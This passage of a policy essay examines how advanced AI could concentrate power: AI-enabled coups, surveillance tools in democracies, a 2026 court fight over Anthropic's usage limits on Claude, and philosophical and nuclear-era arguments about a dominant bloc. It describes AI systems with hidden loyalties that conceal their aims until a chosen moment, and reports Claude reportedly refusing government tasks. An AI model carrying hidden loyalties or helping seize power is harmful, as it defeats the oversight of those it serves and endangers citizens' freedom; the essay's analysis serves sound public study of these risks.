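| Money | Taxpayers and Congress | Taxes on a few AI companies replace taxes on wages |
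| Weapons | Many private manufacturers | A few companies control the best AI |
| Officials to enforce rules | The officials themselves | AI does the paperwork and the watching |

In Friedberg's account, Washington relied heavily on nuclear weapons in place of soldiers because it couldn't raise an army as large as the Soviet one. Nuclear weapons are useless for policing citizens. A shortage of soldiers today would push Washington towards drones and surveillance, which work as well against a crowd at home as against a foreign army. Public resistance to conscription, which once protected American liberty, could now endanger it by encouraging the government to build these tools.

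Automation would also create new needs that people could refuse to meet. Data centres require land, water and electricity, and towns can refuse to host them. This is a real restraint during construction, but a much weaker one once the data centre is running.

### How a small group could do without everyone else

Tom Davidson, whose growth model suggested that one country might outgrow the rest, has also studied how one person might take over that country. He, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is well beyond what existed when they wrote. They identify three risk factors:

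- Open loyalty to a leader. An army or government could replace its staff with AI that puts one person's orders first. This could happen without a plot. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when they conflict.
- Hidden loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly working for somebody else, like a human spy. Researchers have already built simple models that conceal their aims until a chosen moment. If AI systems with a hidden loyalty develop the next generation, they might pass it on, and it could eventually reach an army whose own inspectors find nothing wrong.
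- Exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves, perhaps for good security reasons, and have millions of copies working on strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks.

These factors reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him could order it to build hidden loyalties into products for other people. Exclusive access to the best models would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to find.

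The people best placed to attempt a takeover would have different advantages. A head of government has legal authority over the army and can declare emergencies, but needs someone else to build the AI. Senior officers control weapons and may have access to secret cyber capabilities, but normally have no claim to govern. Company leaders have neither legal authority nor an army, but they control how their AI is trained. If it became good enough at running factories, they might be able to build an army in secret.

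Forethought distinguishes a coup, which uses force or the threat of it, from backsliding, which happens within the system and doesn't require soldiers, as in Hungary under Orbán. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even failed coups are rare in mature democracies, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI could help with democratic backsliding long before it could carry out a coup. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a president could have every opponent's tax returns, building permits and campaign accounts checked for mistakes while ignoring his supporters' mistakes. He could also use AI to replace officials who would otherwise leak the plan or refuse to take part, including those who run elections.

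As a safeguard, engineers could train an AI system to obey the law. It might then refuse to surround a parliament, but it could still audit one critic of the president after another, since each audit would be lawful. The abuse lies in how the president chose the targets, which an AI system working on one case at a time may be unable to detect.

### Reasons it might fail

Rival companies are probably the best protection against exclusive access. As long as several developers have similar models, none can easily overpower the rest, and each has a strong motive to expose a competitor's plot. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous, but expects rising costs, faster AI research or a government takeover to reduce the number of developers. There are still enough frontier developers for competition to offer some protection.

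Competition helps less against hidden loyalties. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's AI, and each company's systems independently have a 10% chance of containing a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three do is 0.1%, compared with 10% if one company supplied everything. But the chance that at least one does is 27%. Having several suppliers therefore protects the country if a plotter needs the whole army, but not if a third of it is enough. A third might be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

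Federalism spreads power more widely. American states run their own elections, which makes it hard for a president to rig a national one. States also run their own police, and governors normally command the National Guard. Federalism offers less protection against an AI-equipped army, because the president can take command of the Guard and no state has an AI laboratory that competes with the leading companies.

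Courts can declare a takeover illegal, but they have no army and depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI replaced those officials, its designers would decide how far it obeyed the courts. An agency's AI could ignore court orders, or carry them out faster and more completely than a reluctant bureaucracy does.

Armies also change slowly. The first American squadron of F-35 fighters became ready for combat in 2015, nearly 14 years after the Pentagon chose the manufacturer. Davidson and his co-authors reply that competition will force armies to hurry, and that a plotter wouldn't need a fully automated army. The war in Ukraine supports their point about speed. But the battalions in past coups succeeded partly because other soldiers thought resistance was hopeless or not worth dying for, and human soldiers might react differently to a few thousand drones working for a chief executive.

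Finally, rulers need the public to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and installed a politician named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike across Germany, and he gave up after four days. An AI workforce might let a coup leader survive such a strike today, but only once AI can run power stations, railways and food supplies. If armies are automated well before the rest of the economy, there will be years when a coup leader could seize the capital but could not keep the country working if people went on strike.

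Given these objections, a sudden coup by AI is unlikely in the next few years, but it becomes much more likely if AI research accelerates and one project pulls ahead. The objections give little reassurance about a popular leader who already controls the government and uses AI to exercise lawful powers selectively.

### Authoritarian tools in democracies

Governments of every kind already use AI in ways that could help such a leader. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez traced six AI systems from the first idea to their current use. They had expected systems in democracies to differ greatly from those in autocracies in the features that enable authoritarian practices.

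| System | Use | Problem | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Reading number plates | Police log vague reasons for their searches | Expanding |
| Facial-recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects in the street | Operators have wide discretion and no clear law to follow | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | More false alarms about non-Dutch applicants | Amsterdam shut it down |
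| Lavender, Israel | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a check | Reportedly no longer in use |
| IJOP, China | Flagging people in Xinjiang to the police | Treats religious donations and facial expressions as suspicious | Expanding |
| Sfera, Russia | Paying for the Moscow metro by face | Police used it to detain protesters | Expanding |

Officials in both democracies and autocracies combined databases collected for different purposes, exempted security agencies from the rules, and relied on human checks that users could skip. The Israeli military disputes the account of Lavender and says its analysts verify each target against international law.

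The American surveillance system is unusual because nobody is fully in charge of it. Flock Safety, a private company, has cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and the businesses, homeowners' associations and other customers who buy them own the footage. Local police share data informally with federal agencies, which lets those agencies get around state laws. A president who wanted to track his opponents' cars would not have to build a new system. Decentralisation makes this one harder to regulate or dismantle, although it normally protects liberty.

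Six systems are far too few to measure how common such problems are, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* looks only for features that enable abuse, leaving protective ones for later research. The study therefore doesn't show that Americans are in as much danger from their police as Uyghurs are from theirs. The study itself reports that Amsterdam let outsiders test SlimmeCheck, published the results and closed the system when it performed badly, whereas the Chinese authorities disclosed no results from trials of IJOP.

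IJOP's cameras use advanced computer vision, but the system reportedly uses simple rules to select people for detention. A democracy could therefore acquire most of the tools of a police state without the superhuman AI in the coup scenarios.

### The American rating

The study classes the United States as a liberal democracy, meaning one with strong courts, legislatures and civil rights as well as fair elections. But in its annual report of March 2026, V-Dem, the Swedish research institute behind one of the main democracy indexes, downgraded the country to an electoral democracy. It was the first time in more than 50 years that the United States had not qualified as a liberal democracy, and V-Dem put its score at about the level of 1965. The largest changes concerned the limits on presidential power, which defenders of democratic dominance also rely on to keep AI from being misused.

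V-Dem's scores rely mainly on experts' answers to questions about each country, so the experts' mood may affect them. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy. V-Dem researchers replied that a leader can undermine courts and the press well before he becomes unbeatable at the polls. Both points apply to the United States. Its downgrade is a serious warning, but a single year of expert scores can't establish that the damage will last, and there is no good evidence that AI caused it.

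### Anthropic against the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court over who decides how a democracy may use its most powerful AI, a question that had been mostly theoretical. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first frontier developer to put models on the department's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, with no exceptions set by a supplier.

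On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal finding that the company was a supply-chain risk, though Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received one of the documents, the "Determination", only on 19 March. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and banned contractors from using them in defence work.

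The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down in August. The law behind it concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found that this did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract. She also concluded that the government was unconstitutionally punishing a critic, writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which made little sense if officials truly feared sabotage.

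The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive, though it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might stop Claude from performing necessary work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

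In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

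### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that the military should answer to elected officials. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Voters chose the president and Congress can change the laws on weapons, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A supplier that can decide which operations an army may carry out has political power, and a different company might use it to refuse to help defend an ally it disliked or to demand a favour in the middle of a war.

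The technical problem the department raised is also real. Whoever trains an army's AI has some control over that army, which is the danger Forethought describes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory update it. It also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

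Anthropic replies that the department could have bought something else. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures before using a label normally reserved for companies from adversary countries. Refusing to buy a product would protect the army from an unreliable supplier. Forbidding contractors to use it in their defence work also provides some protection, but it costs the company much more and discourages other companies from setting similar limits.

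Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported Anthropic in a brief in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the brief argues that Hegseth announced his decision four days before the formal determination and supplied the reasons afterwards. The officials warn that developers will not dare to build safeguards if the department can blacklist them for any it dislikes.

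Blanche is right that companies shouldn't normally decide how elected governments defend their countries. But that argument relies on voters being able to reverse a bad decision, and mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers could take that ability away. "All lawful purposes" is also a weak limit when the laws are older than the technology. If it is legal to buy location data on millions of people, it may also be legal to use AI to work out from that data who attends which protests.

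Anthropic's limits are no substitute for law either. They last only as long as its executives keep them, and the department can buy from a competitor that has none. Congress is the obvious body to decide which uses of AI are off-limits, but it hasn't done so, and Anthropic and the department are mostly arguing over that decision.

The dispute also tested one of the safeguards in which Forethought puts most hope. Davidson and his co-authors recommend terms of service that restrict how governments use AI, because a government can't rewrite a contract alone. The Defense Department couldn't make Anthropic agree, but it could punish the company for refusing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that, under the court's reading, a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers can apply to domestic ones whose restrictions get in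 the government's way. A procurement law meant for foreign enemies can therefore be used against domestic critics, as Madison worried armies would be.

### Amodei's rule and a drone fleet

Amodei has proposed that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic AI harder to judge because democracies may need them to defend themselves.

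Suppose China is preparing to invade Taiwan and can jam the radio links between American drones and their human pilots. Drones that choose their own targets would still work, so the United States builds 100,000 of them. Sinking an invasion fleet with autonomous drones doesn't make a country more like a dictatorship, so the programme seems to pass Amodei's test. The drones deter the invasion and go into storage in California. Nobody has misused them, but the president now commands a force with no pilots who could refuse an order to fly over Los Angeles.

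The rule is about how a government uses AI, but Madison's warning concerned what it owns. One could repair the rule by applying it to command as well as use. A force that obeys one person unconditionally makes a democracy more like its adversaries even when unused. Requiring several independent officials to activate it at home would avoid this. Amodei wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, so he would probably accept this change. But a safeguard that can stop a president might also fail, or delay the drones, on the first day of a war. If the drones were the only way to save Taiwan, some people would reasonably accept a weaker safeguard, and the rule doesn't specify how weak it may be.

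A system's purpose can't settle such cases either. Chinese officials justify IJOP on security grounds, much as American police justify number-plate cameras, and it did follow deadly attacks in the region. A better way to apply Amodei's rule to surveillance is to ask whether the people being watched can discover the system, challenge it before an independent judge and elect somebody who will switch it off. Amsterdam's welfare system passes this test, but a secret programme that searches everyone's messages for foreign agents would fail it even if it caught some.

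### The checks that exist now

Courts have restrained the government in part of the Anthropic dispute, but they are slow and tend to defer to the executive in wartime. The D.C. Circuit's final ruling came after the 180 days for removing Claude had run out. When the court refused to pause the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing military AI "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reports. If competition with China never ends, the government will always have a similar argument.

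The newest check is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help against a chief executive who wanted a private AI workforce, because a plot is harder to hide from an auditor who can inspect training records and a board that knows what to ask.

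However, the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump described it as morally binding. A company that planned to break it could limit what the auditor saw, and even a thorough inspection might not detect a hidden loyalty.

The larger gap is that the accord's reported commitments apply to companies, while a head of government is at least as well placed to misuse AI. Trump supervises the companies through the official he chooses to oversee the accord, but nobody in the accord supervises him. Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit.

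## Power over people outside the bloc

Suppose a democratic bloc achieved AI dominance, kept its own elections fair, sold its AI to every peaceful country at a reasonable price, and made sensible rules about dangerous uses. People in Ghana or Brazil would still live under those rules without a vote on who makes them. Some philosophers think this would wrong them even if the rules never hurt them.

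### The kindly master

The best-known argument for this view comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who has revived a Roman idea of freedom. He told the online magazine Persuasion that the Romans thought having a master made a person unfree, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind. The slave may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit (2026) holds in *Domination and Subordination* that the slave is unfree no matter how much latitude the master allows.

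Pettit's term for the freedom that the slave lacks is "non-domination". In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), he says that you are free in a choice to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere in it arbitrarily, meaning intentionally and without your permission or control. People can interfere by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving you about it. To be free, you must be safe from such interference even if you were to choose differently or powerful people were to stop liking you.

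A benevolent colonial governor may protect his subjects from one another very well, but they can't make him continue. A people that fully controls its own government can still be dominated from abroad, for example by a stronger state or a multinational corporation. Pettit argues that its citizens then lose some of their freedom at home too, because their government answers partly to an outside power they don't control.

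If Ghana's hospitals, courts and tax office all ran on American AI, Washington could stop the service, raise its price, or have the models give Ghanaian ministers slightly slanted advice. Slanted advice would be hard to detect, and countries that depend on foreign oil face nothing like it. Even if Washington never did any of this, Ghana's parliament would have to think about the hospitals before it voted for anything that might annoy Washington, and historians would find no act of American coercion. Pettit suggests testing such a relationship by asking whether the two countries' representatives can speak frankly to each other, without one side needing "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant", and Ghana's representatives probably couldn't speak that way to Washington.

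Pettit thinks there are limits to what countries are entitled to do. They have no right to attack their neighbours or ruin the climate, and a country that accepts limits by signing a treaty is not thereby dominated. The same ban on using AI to design bioweapons could therefore be acceptable as a treaty but an act of domination as an order from Washington.

He also thinks that dominating a state is bad only when its citizens control it, because they are the ones who lose their freedom. His argument therefore gives Ghana a much stronger objection to being dominated than it gives the Chinese Communist Party, although Chinese citizens could reasonably complain that a foreign power would dominate them in addition to their own government.

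Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni emphasise in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation also gives private organisations new ways to dominate states. If one San Francisco company supplied all of Ghana's AI, it could dominate Ghana, and even American voters might have no control over it.

Other philosophers doubt that non-domination is the right ideal. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that people's real complaint is about being placed beneath others in a hierarchy. Pettit's latest paper answers him, but the dispute matters little here, because a country whose hospitals depend on another country's goodwill seems to have a complaint under either theory.

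### Kant on universal monarchy

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant considered the similar question of whether the strongest state should rule all the others to stop them fighting. He thought that even a world of rival states was better than a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism". He reasoned that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so the despotism would eventually collapse into anarchy. He wanted peace to come from a balance between vigorous competitors.

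AI weakens Kant's point that laws lose force with distance, because a government with enough AI might enforce a law in Accra as firmly as in Washington. But this makes the despotism he warned of worse, because his despot eventually lost control.

Kant also answered people who think that good administration matters more than the form of government. Marcus Aurelius was one of Rome's best emperors, but his successor was the appalling Commodus. Marcus's good rule was therefore no evidence for a constitution that let Commodus follow him. Foreigners under a dominant America would have the same problem. A president who treated them well might be followed by one who didn't, and they would have no vote in choosing the successor.

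Still, Kant hoped that a powerful and enlightened people would found a republic, that other states would join it in a federation, and that the federation would gradually spread. This is quite close to Amodei's coalition. The main difference is that Kant's league protects its members' freedom without acquiring power over them, while Amodei's would control the chips. Kant probably had revolutionary France in mind. Within ten years of his writing this, Napoleon had crowned himself emperor, and he went on to conquer much of Europe.

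### Existing inequality and worse masters

One reply is that outsiders already live under unequal power. The United States can shut a Ghanaian bank out of the dollar system, and small countries have always had to accommodate large ones. If every world that has ever existed falls short of Pettit's ideal, the ideal may not help us much in judging AI.

But domination is a matter of degree. In Pettit's extreme case, the stronger party can interfere easily, unopposed and without harm to itself. Today a government that quarrels with the United States can turn to China, the EU or India, and American retaliation usually does Americans some harm too. AI dominance would bring Ghana closer to the extreme case by removing those alternatives and letting the United States retaliate with little harm to itself.

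A better reply is that a mild form of domination may prevent a terrible one. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and borders Russia, and Moscow ruled it until 1991. Estonians depend on American goodwill for their defence, but they are far freer than they would be under Russian occupation.

This reply is convincing for Estonia, partly because Estonia chose the arrangement and can end it. Any NATO member can leave with a year's notice. A country that had rebuilt its government around American AI could also decide to leave, but it might have no workable alternative. The reply also justifies only as much power as protection requires. Estonia needs the United States to be able to stop a Russian invasion, which takes much less power than being able to dictate to Brazil.

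### Four years with the only bomb

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest thing to a test of how a dominant democracy treats outsiders. It lasted from the first atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). During those four years no other country could retaliate with atomic weapons, yet the United States did not use the bomb again after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

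*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that many people wanted the United States to use or threaten force against the Soviet Union. They included generals such as Curtis LeMay and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. The military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept international control of atomic energy or have its atomic facilities bombed by the United States.

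The idea of preventive war also reached the White House. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes an official report of December 1947 on the atomic tests at Bikini. The report called for the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent it to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, acknowledging that the decision was his. Truman never adopted the policy, and later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950 the air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he recommended preventive war in an interview.

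Principle had something to do with this restraint. Gentile thinks that the American ideal of never throwing the first punch helped to keep preventive war from becoming official policy. But the United States also had good practical reasons to hold back:

- It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and just over 100 in 1949. In September 1945 the army's air planners had asked for at least 123.
- The army had shrunk from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, while Soviet forces could have overrun much of Western Europe.
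- A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs predicted that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but might make the population more determined to fight.
- The public was sick of war, and officials were so confident of their lead that they saw no hurry.

Support for preventive war grew appreciably among Americans only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

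So the government declined to start a war that it had no easy way of winning. This is reassuring about Truman, but less so about a bloc that could win easily. AI dominance would remove most of the practical reasons on the list, leaving principle as nearly the only restraint. But people called for preventive war largely because they feared what would happen once the monopoly ended. A bloc that expected its dominance to last would have less reason to attack anyone, since it could probably get what it wanted by asking.

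The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States surprisingly little influence. Secretary of State James Byrnes found that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations with the Soviets, who kept tightening their control of Eastern Europe. Even with the monopoly, the United States was hardly dominant in the sense that matters for AI.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, though on its own terms. In a March 1946 report written mainly by J. Robert Oppenheimer, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no one country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

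Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and rewrote parts of its plan. In his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and that punishment might include atomic attack. The plan would begin with an international survey of Soviet resources and end with the United States giving up its bombs.

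Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could find out what the Soviets had and then walk away, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint. He said the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their secrets about their research and their uranium, and Washington wanted to learn both before deciding whether to continue.

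The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko responded with an equally lopsided plan. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months and punish its own violators. The Americans would have disarmed before they could tell whether the Soviets were cheating. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that negotiations couldn't be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others into accepting its plan. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

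More generous American terms probably wouldn't have saved the plan. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, and goodwill couldn't easily have solved that problem.

Oppenheimer put much of the blame on the Soviets, but he thought Americans should also ask why they had failed at something so important to them. According to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), he criticised Washington for working through UN forums that had no real power instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for calling for openness while keeping its own secrets.

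The episode still counts as restraint, because some senior American officials seriously considered handing the most powerful weapon in history to an international body. It is hard to imagine Stalin's officials doing the same. However, Baruch put the American sacrifice last, which the stronger side in a negotiation can usually insist on. A dominant AI bloc could make a similar offer to countries with no bargaining power, though it might be more reluctant than the United States was to make one. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, more nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

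### Why a victor might tie its own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry gives a more hopeful account of the same period. He asks why countries that win great wars sometimes limit their own power. The winner can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that bind everyone, including itself. Ikenberry thinks a far-sighted winner will often build institutions because it knows its advantage won't last. It accepts some limits while it is strong in exchange for rules that others will keep following after it weakens. It also doesn't have to force them to comply each time. Weaker countries agree because the rules make the winner less likely to bully or abandon them.

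Democracies are supposed to be especially good at this bargain because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials, which makes a democracy's promises easier to believe. After 1945 the United States built the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO with its allies, but these institutions bound it rather loosely. In 1971, for instance, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting the allies whose monetary system depended on it. Most allies stayed anyway, which suggests they still thought the bargain was worthwhile.

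An example with invented numbers shows how much the bargain depends on the victor expecting to decline. Suppose the victor loses 10 a year by binding itself while it is strong, gains 30 a year from it afterwards, and looks 50 years ahead.

| Years until the victor declines | Total cost | Total benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 900 | +700 |
| 40 | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| No decline within 50 years | 500 | 0 | −500 |

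A victor that isn't sure what will happen may still want insurance. But if the only possibilities are decline after 20 years and no decline at all, it must think decline at least 42% likely for the bargain to pay. Dominance in AI is, by definition, an advantage that lasts, so the bloc would have the least reason to bind itself when outsiders most needed it to. (A bloc that feared terrible revenge after its decline would value the insurance more.)

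The other motives weaken too. In the Cold War, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend against the Soviet army, and it wanted prosperous Europeans to buy American goods. A bloc with robot soldiers and workers would have little use for foreign ones. If it also produced most of the world's output, it could do without most foreign customers. And if AI made rules cheap to enforce, the bloc would save little by getting others to follow them willingly.

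The bloc might still want other countries' minerals or land. Its voters might care about treating foreigners decently, perhaps a great deal, since it is easier to be generous when you are rich and safe. But that is a hope about the voters' character, and Ikenberry's theory was attractive because it didn't depend on such hopes.

The leader's motive to share power should be strongest before it becomes dominant, while it still needs its allies. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that agreements to share power after very advanced AI arrives may be feasible only if countries make them beforehand.

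### Allies with access but little control

Allies contribute to the bloc's power, but they don't necessarily gain any control over it. Britain, for example, started the first serious atomic bomb programme, then moved its scientists into the American one as a junior partner. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

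Europe's position in AI is weaker than Britain's was, because it has more to replace. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), observes that the European Union leads the world in regulating digital markets but depends heavily on outside providers for AI's core infrastructure. He asks whether democracies can govern a technology whose main components are beyond their political control. European firms held only about 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group.

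The International Criminal Court in The Hague illustrates Europeans' worry about being cut off from American technology. In 2025, after the United States had imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative. The possibility of being cut off was enough to make the court leave, whether or not Microsoft had blocked the account, much as Pettit would expect.

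Governments and companies elsewhere have tried to become less dependent:

- In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres.
- In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that chip factories need, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral. In the same month Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus.
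- In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together, warning that countries that aren't at the table are on the menu.

None of this comes close to making these countries independent. The new European data centres will probably be full of Nvidia chips, and Carney's middle powers have yet to build a frontier model together. But even without the best AI, a country is harder to bully if it has AI good enough to keep its hospitals and ministries working during a dispute.

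It helps to distinguish how much an ally actually has.

| What the ally has | What the leader can still do |
|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | Stop, slow or secretly alter the service |
| A copy of the model in its own data centre | Withhold the next version and new chips |
| Enough chips to train its own models | Stay ahead, and use its own AI as it likes |
| A vote on what the leader builds and how it uses it | Only what its partners accept |

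The White House mostly offers the first two. Amodei's coalition would offer more, since its members would share chips freely and coordinate their safety rules. But he doesn't propose giving Japan a vote on what the United States does with its own AI. Members would share access and much of the means of production, while control of the best models would stay with whoever holds it now.

Even allies' access to AI chips can depend on decisions they don't make. The Biden administration's licensing system of January 2025 put Germany in the top group of countries but left out Poland, although both belong to NATO and the EU. Washington never enforced the system, but Poland had no vote on creating it or on the decision not to enforce it.

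### Whether the dependence is worth it

Many allies would accept all this, and they have a good case. Western Europe relied on American protection throughout the Cold War, and it became rich and stayed free. Building a rival to the best American models would cost billions that could otherwise go to schools or pensions. A government that insisted on a second-rate national model out of pride might give its patients worse diagnoses. Nearly every country depends on foreigners for vaccines or aircraft, and most people don't feel that this takes away their freedom.

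The United States has also let allies say no. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country, and they did. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Moscow sent tanks. This difference mattered most to the people living under the two relationships, and describing both only as domination leaves it out.

Still, France was in a strong position. It had tested its own atomic bomb in 1960, and the United States needed European support against the Soviet Union. Washington's tolerance was real but also prudent. Without a Soviet threat, a France that relied on American AI to run its army and power grid could find Washington less tolerant.

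The bargain is therefore worth more to countries that need protection. Estonia might sensibly accept heavy dependence because the alternative could be invasion. Brazil faces no such threat from its neighbours, so protection is worth much less to it, and the case for dependence rests almost entirely on the quality of the AI. Either country would get better terms with a second supplier.

### Rules that nobody can correct

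Even a bloc with good intentions would make mistakes, and some might become permanent through political lock-in, where the people living under an arrangement can no longer reverse it. Rivals usually make lock-in less likely because they do things differently and other people can see the results.

Drug approval is a good example, because Amodei wants his coalition to harmonise it. In the late 1950s a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. It went on sale in dozens of countries and harmed about 10,000 babies. In the United States the reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it, which protected most American babies. A single authority deciding for every country could have blocked the drug everywhere or approved it everywhere.

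Suppose five authorities, each responsible for the same number of people, independently have a 20% chance of making a certain mistake. On average, a fifth of the population will initially suffer from it, the same as if one such authority decided for everyone. But the chance that all five make the mistake is only 0.03%, compared with 20% for a single authority, so there will almost always be one that got it right for the others to learn from.

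People also need the power to act on what they learn. During the Great Depression, most governments believed they had to keep their currencies tied to gold. Britain left the gold standard in 1931, and countries that left early generally recovered sooner than those that stayed longer, such as France, which left in 1936. If a dominant power had sincerely believed in the gold standard and been able to enforce it everywhere, no country could have left, and no one would have seen that leaving helped.

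Under a dominant AI bloc, a bad rule on AI exports might harm Ghanaians, while only American voters could change it. The people most affected could appeal to the American government but could not vote. This limits how far defenders of the bloc can rely on the fact that democracies correct themselves. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, but the American drinkers it affected could vote.

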